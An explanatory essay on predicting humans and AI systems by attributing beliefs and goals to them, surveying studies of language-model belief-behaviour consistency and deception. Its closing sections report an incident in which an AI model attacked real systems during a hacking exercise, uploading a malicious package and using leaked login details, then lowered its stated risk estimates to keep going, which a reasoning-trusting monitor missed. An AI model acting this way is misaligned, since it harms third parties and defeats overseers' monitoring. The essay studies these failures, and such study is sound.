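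The explanation of the guessing game depends on which mental operations the model includes. If each guess takes ten seconds, a player who could remember to guess left every time would win 252 prizes an hour. To explain why people don't always guess left, a theorist has to suppose that remembering this rule takes effort or that they haven't learned it.

A theorist could explain any error this way, by supposing that the thinking behind it used no resources and that every better method used more than its benefits justified. Whatever the agent did would then count as the best use of its resources. The charge of emptiness applies here too, because a theorist can invent these resource demands to fit the behavior, just as one can invent desires. In a commentary on Lieder and Griffiths's article, Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs similarly objected that the approach doesn't restrict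 what counts as a limit, so theorists can appeal to time in one study, memory in another and attention in a third. They preferred to use the same limit in every case, on how much information the mind can carry.

Lieder and Griffiths reply that mental limits are real and that researchers can measure them separately, for example with tests of memory or processing speed. Where that isn't possible, researchers should check the limits they assume against behaviour they didn't use to choose them. This would make the theory testable, but Lieder and Griffiths admit that researchers often have to estimate the limits from the behaviour they want to explain, which makes the models hard to refute in practice.

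The best answer to the objection is a new prediction. Lieder and colleagues used a computer to derive the best way to choose between bets when looking up each possible payoff takes effort. When little is at stake and one outcome is much more likely than the rest, the best method is to look only at the payoffs for that outcome and take the first bet that pays enough. Psychologists hadn't described this strategy, and a follow-up experiment found that people use it in just those conditions.

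People can also fall short of the theory's standard. In one set of planning problems, they achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off and agreed with the best strategy about 55% of the time. In simple perceptual tasks, such as judging which way most of a set of dots is moving, people gather more evidence than they should. An observer who assumed that people make the best use of their resources would have been wrong in these cases, so the assumption can be tested once we fix how much weight to give the time and effort of thinking.

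### Deciding how long to decide

If thinking takes time and effort, an agent apparently has to decide how much of it to do, and that decision takes thought too. In Thorstad's example, a person deciding how much to save for retirement could first decide how to make that decision, and before that, how to choose a way of making it, and so on without end. The philosopher Jon Elster suggested stopping at some level by satisficing. Thorstad objects that this doesn't end the regress, because a satisficer can still deliberate about what standard to set and which options to look at first.

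Lieder and Griffiths answer that people rarely have to solve the problem themselves, because evolution, childhood development and experience have already given them methods that work fairly well. Cherniak similarly thought that the choice of which feasible inferences to attempt must eventually rest on habit or natural selection. Thorstad instead treats each level as a separate problem. For most of the higher levels, it is best to do nothing, because the effort of thinking about them would outweigh the benefit. People also don't need elaborate theories about their own thinking, since a feeling that an answer may be wrong can be enough to make them check it.

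These replies are good enough for prediction. The agents in Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model draw their budgets at random and never decide how long to think, so the regress doesn't arise for them. The regress matters more when an observer predicts the budget by assuming it is the best one. The observer then has to assume that evolution or experience has already found a good budget, which is more plausible for crossing a road than for choosing a pension.

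Thorstad also insists that a good method can produce a bad choice. The hotel guest may be right to satisfice, but she still booked a worse room than she could have had, and would probably change her booking if someone showed her the other rooms. An observer who wants to help her shouldn't assume she has the room she wants just because her method was sensible.

### Errors that more thinking wouldn't fix

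Models of limited search work best for errors that become rarer when the agent has more time or an easier problem. The agent in the maze would have found the storeroom with a larger search budget. Adding a chance of random acts accounts for occasional slips. Letting the agent confuse its goals accounts for misspellings, but only because Alanqary and colleagues specified in advance which goals an agent might confuse. They left open whether observers also understand other failings, such as inconsistency over time or false beliefs about how the environment works.

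Present bias differs from limited planning ability. The smoker who lets someone lock her cigarettes away has foreseen that she would otherwise smoke them the next day. An observer who modelled her as a limited planner might conclude that she can't foresee the harm of smoking and explain it to her, which wouldn't help.

Faulty values can also look like a limited search. The chess program that values a knight at thirty pawns will pass up wins that require giving up a knight. An observer who assumes it is trying to win, as Jacob and colleagues assumed of their chess players, will estimate that it searches only a few moves ahead. The observer would then expect the program to find those wins if it had more time, but more time will only make it better at keeping its knights.

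A bug may cause errors that have nothing to do with how hard the problem is. The program whose counter overflows at move forty plays the first legal move on its list, however obvious the best move is. A model that allows for slips could treat this as a random act, but it would then assign the same probability to such a blunder on every move, whereas someone who had watched three games would expect it at move forty.

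## Does treating AI systems as rational agents predict what they do?

An engineer can read a chess program's code to find out why it blundered, but reading the code is much less useful for a large language model, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training. People therefore often predict what these models will do by attributing beliefs and goals to them, and researchers have begun to measure how well this works.

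The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman proposed a criterion for such measurements in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). Under this criterion, a form of interpretationism, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Bibliotechnism, the Novel Reference Problem, and the Attitudes of LLMs*, had applied a similar criterion to language models that make up a name and use it for something new. This behavior is hard to explain if the models are mere copying devices, but easy to explain if they have intentions. Lederman and Mahowald stressed that, under interpretationism, very simple creatures can have beliefs without being conscious or intelligent. Meeting the criterion is therefore evidence about how to predict a model, but leaves open whether it is conscious.

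### One belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026) turned the criterion into an experiment in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. Suppose a model reads a patient's age, weight and medical history, and believes to some degree that the patient has kidney disease. That single degree of belief should explain its answers to many different questions about the patient. An observer who sees some of the answers should be able to infer the belief and predict the rest.

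Smolin and Wilder used 500 cases of each of three kinds:

- Patients from a US health survey, who might have chronic kidney disease
- Players in Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, who might be werewolves
- Social science experiments, in which the average response might be higher in one condition than in the other

They gave nine models 16 prompts about each case. The models ranged from Gemma 3 4B, which is small, to GPT-5.6 Terra. Three prompts asked how likely the fact was, as a number, in words or as a range. One asked for a simple decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve asked for decisions at four levels of risk, each worded in three ways. At one of these levels, the instructions amounted to the following:

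- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%.
- Treat missing a case as four times as costly as screening a healthy patient.
- Consider a bet that gains four points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise.

Anyone who maximises expected value will say yes to all three if the probability is above 20%, and no if it is below.

Smolin and Wilder assumed that a model becomes more likely to say yes as its degree of belief rises. The odds of something are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% gives odds of 1/4. Their formula for each decision amounts to

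odds of saying yes = (odds of the fact, according to the belief ÷ odds at the threshold)^s

The threshold is the degree of belief at which the model answers yes half the time. The positive number s sets how sharply the model's answers change around the threshold, much as β does in a noisy-rational model. With a threshold of 20% and s = 3, a model that assigns disease a 10% probability will recommend screening 8% of the time, and one that assigns it a 40% probability will do so 95% of the time.

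The researchers estimated the thresholds and other settings from about two-thirds of the cases, then tested the predictions on a held-out fifth. In the main test, the observer saw a model's three answers about likelihood and predicted its thirteen decisions, or the reverse. For highly capable models, the concordance index was between 0.8 and 0.95, meaning that when a model had answered two cases differently, the predictions ranked them correctly 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions also explained 60–90% of the variation in these models' answers. They were much less accurate for less capable models.

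A harder test was to predict decisions in an unfamiliar wording or subject. The observer learned from two of the three wordings and predicted decisions in the third, or learned from two subjects and predicted decisions in another. For example, it learned from kidney disease and Werewolf and predicted decisions about the social science experiments. The observer still saw some of the model's answers about each new case, which it used to infer the model's belief. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the decisions almost perfectly and explained about 60–80% of the variation, even when both the wording and the subject were new. For weaker models, accuracy fell much more when the setting changed.

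The weaker models also showed strong framing effects. For example, they often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that was worded differently. Smolin and Wilder point out that this could be risk aversion rather than a mistake. These effects were largely absent in the strongest models, whose thresholds were close to the ones in their instructions.

An observer may not need sixteen answers, because asking the best models for one numerical probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined.

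### What the experiment rules out

The objection that such explanations are empty applies here too, because a single hidden number could explain any behaviour if the observer were free to decide what each value meant. For example, there are 8,192 ways to answer thirteen yes-or-no questions, so the observer could number them all and say that a model that gave the 5,417th set of answers had the "belief" 5,417.

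Smolin and Wilder require monotonicity, which means a stronger belief must never make a yes less likely. Suppose a model always answers yes above its threshold for each decision and no below it. As its belief rises from 0 to 1, its thirteen answers change from no to yes one at a time, so at most 14 of the 8,192 patterns are possible. If it also treats the three wordings alike, its answers to the twelve decisions with stated risks can form only five of 4,096 patterns. The formula allows for noise, so other patterns can occur, but a model that often produced them would be hard to predict. Smolin and Wilder also tried using two hidden numbers and more flexible curves, but neither change detectably improved the predictions.

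Wilder argues in *Do LLMs have beliefs?* that an observer needs some standard of rationality to specify how beliefs should affect actions, because a system can be perfectly predictable without having beliefs. The monotonicity requirement sets such a standard without assuming that the model draws every inference or reaches the right probability.

The experiment provides much less evidence about desires. In twelve of the thirteen decisions, the prompt specified which risks the model should accept, so the observer didn't have to infer its desires. Each decision was also a single answer about a yes-or-no fact. A simple medical calculator that worked out a risk score and compared it with the stated threshold would pass perfectly. Interpretationists can accept that the calculator has a belief, but its success would be no evidence of how it would pursue a goal over several hours. Smolin and Wilder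 leave such longer tasks to future work.

### When confidence and action come apart

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* that the confidence models report on fixed questions doesn't align with what the models do in interactive settings.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) examined whether models decline to answer when a mistake would be costly. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses nine, and declining earns nothing, a model should answer only when it is at least 90% confident. At 70% confidence, answering loses two points on average. The models' confidence reports were often informative, but the models kept answering even when penalties were high. They would have lost much less by following a rule based on their reported confidence.

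A model that ignores the confidence threshold in its instructions is not acting rationally, but its behaviour may still be predictable. If it answers whenever its confidence is above 50%, when the instructions set a higher threshold, an observer who learns the threshold it actually uses can still predict from its beliefs when it will answer. If it answers regardless of its confidence, the observer can predict that too, but knowing its beliefs doesn't help. Smolin and Wilder's main test estimates each threshold from the model's behaviour, so a model could do well on it while ignoring the stated threshold. Their tests with new wordings are stricter because they rely on the stated threshold.

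Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, developed a test of whether a model's decisions are consistent with the probabilities it reports. One requirement is that a belief should reflect everything the model knows that is relevant to the fact. Suppose a model gives each of 200 patients a 10% chance of kidney disease and recommends screening half of them. If 15 of the 100 it would screen have the disease and only 5 of the others do, its decisions must reflect information that its stated probability left out. Wilder, who worked on both studies, reports that strong models come close to meeting such conditions, though not completely. Smolin and Wilder applied the same requirement to the beliefs they had inferred and found only small violations in highly capable models.

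Smolin and Wilder also cite a study by Chacha Chen and colleagues and another by Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths as evidence that models' stated probabilities break the rules of probability, but they reply that people's do too. The people who rated "Republican lawyer" as more likely than "lawyer" made this error, yet we can still predict much of what people do from their beliefs. A violation matters to the observer if it affects the decision being predicted. Someone who overestimates the chance that two things will both go wrong may buy too much insurance, and an observer who assumes consistent probabilities won't predict that.

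### Do models fail consistently?

An observer can learn to expect an error that a model makes every time, but can only estimate the frequency of one that comes and goes. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of models' error is of each kind. They gave a model the same question many times and divided its error into two parts. Bias is the part that comes from its average answer being wrong, and variance is the part that comes from its answers differing between runs:

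error = bias² + variance

They call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". The table shows the calculation for a four-option question, using squared differences and counting the chosen option as 1 and the others as 0.

| Answers over many runs | Bias² | Variance | Share from variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 40% of the time, each wrong option 20% | 0.48 | 0.72 | 60% |
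| Right 40% of the time, one wrong option 60% | 0.72 | 0.48 | 40% |
| The same wrong option every time | 2 | 0 | 0% |

The first two models are equally accurate, but an observer can predict the second one's mistakes much better.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks, and questions about AI safety. They usually ran each question at least 30 times. The more a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Harder questions usually take longer, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones, but their errors were considerably less consistent.

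The effect of model size on consistency depended on how hard the questions were. Larger models in the Qwen3 family made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that the models learned the goal faster than they learned to keep moving reliably towards it.

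Hägele and colleagues concluded that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their measure, the share of a model's error that comes from variance, can rise even as the model becomes easier to predict. Suppose an older model gets 40 out of 100 questions wrong and a quarter of its error comes from variance, while a newer one gets 4 wrong and three-quarters of its error comes from variance. The newer model's errors are less consistent, but an observer who always expects the right answer will be correct 96 times instead of 60.

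An AI system can act coherently within each run even when its behavior varies between runs. When fixing a program, it may conclude in one run that the fault is in the database and in another that it is in the login page, then act sensibly on each conclusion. The repairs will pass different tests, which counts as variance, but an observer who reads the first few lines of each run could predict what the system will do next.

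The tasks also had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues didn't think training had rewarded the models for the wrong thing on them. They acknowledge that where training does reward the wrong thing, consistent errors could become the most common kind as models improve. The results are therefore weak evidence about how often a model will learn the wrong goal.

### Changing beliefs or playing a part

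An observer who attributes beliefs to a language model has to consider whether the prompt has changed them. Suppose a model says that a company's head office is in London, but says Leeds after reading a prompt that describes a recent move. It may be lying in the second conversation, or it may have believed the prompt. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, show that a prompt can sometimes appear to change what a model believes, and give this as one reason why clear examples of AI deception are hard to find.

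Role-play raises a similar problem about desires. If a user asks a model to play a dishonest car dealer and the model says that an old car has had one careful owner, it may want to mislead the user, or it may only be following instructions in a fiction. Smith and colleagues think it is unclear whether such cases count as deliberate deception. Sometimes the two explanations predict different behaviour. If the user ends the game and asks seriously about the car, a model that was only playing a part should tell the truth, while one that wanted to mislead the user should keep lying.

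A deceptive act may also be a reflex. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that other researchers trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice. An observer could say that it wants Alice to have false beliefs, but it may only have learned to respond to the name. They compare it with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to fool its owner, or may just have learned that whining opens the door. One can test this by seeing what the dog does when its owner is clearly sceptical. Similarly, if the model still gives Alice a wrong answer after she says that she has the right one in front of her, it is probably responding to her name, because the wrong answer will no longer mislead her.

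*Still no lie detector for LLMs* adds that we have less evidence about a model's beliefs than about a person's. We can learn what people expect of the stock market from how they invest, but the paper points out that a language model only produces text, and that anything in its input may affect that text. The lack of evidence beyond text is less of a problem for current agents, which run programs and use websites for hours at a time. The effect of the input is still a problem, because an agent's input includes everything it has recently done.

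### Which thing has the belief?

We can attribute a belief to a model as a whole, to one conversation with it, or to a persona that it adopts. Wilder asks how we should interpret a model whose personas act in incompatible ways. The model may be a platform that simulates several agents, each with its own beliefs, or it may be one agent, in which case the conflict could show that its beliefs are incoherent.

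Smolin and Wilder tested how much a model's beliefs vary between conversations. They took 30 cases from each subject and had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each one five separate times. They continued each piece of reasoning five times, asking for a probability each time, which gave 750 answers per model in each subject. About half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. For example, a model might argue in one piece that a Werewolf player was suspicious and conclude in another that the same player was innocent.

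When Smolin and Wilder inferred a belief from one piece of reasoning, it helped to predict answers that followed a different piece of reasoning about the same case, though it usually worked better, sometimes much better, for answers that followed the same reasoning. An observer should therefore start with what they know about the model and rely more on the conversation as it continues. Neither of the two models was among the strongest that Smolin and Wilder studied, so the balance may differ for others.

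The experiment didn't compare personas, but the same approach would work for them. Suppose a company tells a model to act as a cautious pharmacist in thousands of conversations. If what the pharmacist persona says in one conversation predicts its behaviour in others better than the model's behaviour without the persona does, it is useful to attribute beliefs to the persona. An observer can use all three levels at once. The knowledge of drugs may come from the model, the caution from the persona, and the belief that this customer is allergic to penicillin from the conversation.

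### From familiar settings to new ones

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has objected that the intentional stance can't support the predictions that matter most for AI risk. If we call a system an agent because we have predicted it successfully by attributing beliefs and desires to it, our evidence comes from the situations we have seen, none of which ended in disaster. Arguments about AI risk depend on predicting its behavior in situations unlike these, and we need some reason to expect the intentional stance to work there too.

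For example, an assistant might report every mistake it makes while people are checking its work, either because it wants to be honest or because it wants to avoid getting caught. Both explanations fit this behaviour perfectly, but they lead to different predictions about what it will do when nobody checks. The same difficulty arose with the beliefs of Bellot and colleagues' medical AI.

One reply is that we can require an intentional explanation to predict behaviour in new situations as well as fit past behaviour. This takes further assumptions about how the system works and what its training tends to produce. These assumptions supplement the intentional stance rather than replace it, by explaining why the stance's predictions should continue to succeed.

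The reply is right about what a good explanation needs, but it leaves Shah's main point intact, since the predictions depend heavily on the extra assumptions. Smolin and Wilder's results show that some predictions transfer, because their observer succeeded in a subject that hadn't been used to fit the formula. But the change from kidney disease to Werewolf is much smaller than the change from answering questions to acting unsupervised on the internet.

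### Three explanations of an intrusion

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, investigated a case where this change happened by accident. It had given Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise against a fictional company and told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of them leaked login details, which the model used to enter a real company's database. Throughout, the model's written reasoning repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation.

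In July 2026, Anthropic said the model appeared to have attacked real systems because it falsely believed they were part of the exercise. In September it withdrew this explanation, saying it had relied too heavily on the model's stated beliefs. At least three explanations fit the original events, and they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | The same evidence, shown alone to a new copy | Stronger signs that the systems are real | A plain statement that they are real |
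|---|---|---|---|
| An honest false belief | The copy also thinks they are simulated | The model changes its mind and stops | It stops |
| A misplaced priority: finishing matters more than any harm | The copy recognises that they are real | The model may admit this but carries on | It carries on |
| Poor weighing of evidence | The copy recognises that they are real | The model explains the signs away and carries on | It stops |

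Anthropic's tests addressed all three predictions. When separate copies of the model were shown each piece of evidence separately, they classified 79% of the pieces as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly identified such signs after only 1% of its actions. This difference is strong evidence against an honest false belief, at least if the copies and the original were equally able to interpret what they saw.

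Anthropic then replayed parts of the run with edited evidence. When the model was about to commit to uploading the package, stronger signs of a real system raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But it still took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of replays, as before. After a plain statement that the system was on the public internet, however, the model never continued with the original upload, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

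No single row of the table fits all of this. Poor weighing doesn't explain why the model carried on after admitting that the target might be real, and a complete disregard for harm doesn't explain why the plain statement stopped the upload. A weaker version of the misplaced priority fits both results. If the model values finishing the exercise at 9 and counts harm to a real company as a loss of 10, it will carry on whenever it thinks the chance of a real target is below 90%. Raising this chance from 10% to 80% changes nothing, but certainty makes it stop. The observer still needs poor weighing to explain why the model so rarely recognised the evidence. Anthropic likewise concluded that the model had reasoned in a biased way and had also been reckless.

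Some of the model's answers suggest that it fitted its stated beliefs to its actions, whereas intentional prediction assumes that actions follow from beliefs. In one replay, Anthropic asked the model how likely its target was to be real, and it answered 5%. When asked why it was continuing despite that chance, it lowered its estimate to 1–2% or less and didn't stop. In replays where the model had admitted some chance of real harm, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time when asked the same kind of question, and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time.

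Another result is hard to explain with any fixed set of beliefs and desires. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were allowed. The table shows how often the model stopped, by the number of turns it had taken since the reminder.

| Turns since the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

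Nothing indicated that the rule had lapsed after three turns. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model's own recent activity makes it more likely to continue. An observer who has learned this tendency from experience can use it to predict the model's behavior, as a chess player can use an opponent's habit of forgetting about a knight.

These results come from edited replays, and Anthropic used other language models to classify much of the output. Anthropic therefore trusts comparisons between conditions more than individual percentages. It has also asked METR, an independent evaluation group, to investigate.

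A false belief did explain part of another incident. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it was allowed to attack it, because the company had the same name as the fictional target and was reachable from the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. We would expect this from an agent that cares about permission and had wrongly believed it had it, although the model was also careless not to check.

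The explanations call for different precautions. If the problem is a false belief, clearer labels on real systems should prevent it. If the model weighs evidence poorly, a fresh copy of the model could judge whether the systems are real. If the model accepts too much risk of harm, neither precaution will be enough, and its developers need to change its training or restrict what it can access. A monitor that accepts the model's reasoning without checking it may repeat the model's mistake. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated.

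Anthropic also built a simulated version of the exercise to test newer models. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right this time, so the test can't show whether they would have stopped on the real internet.
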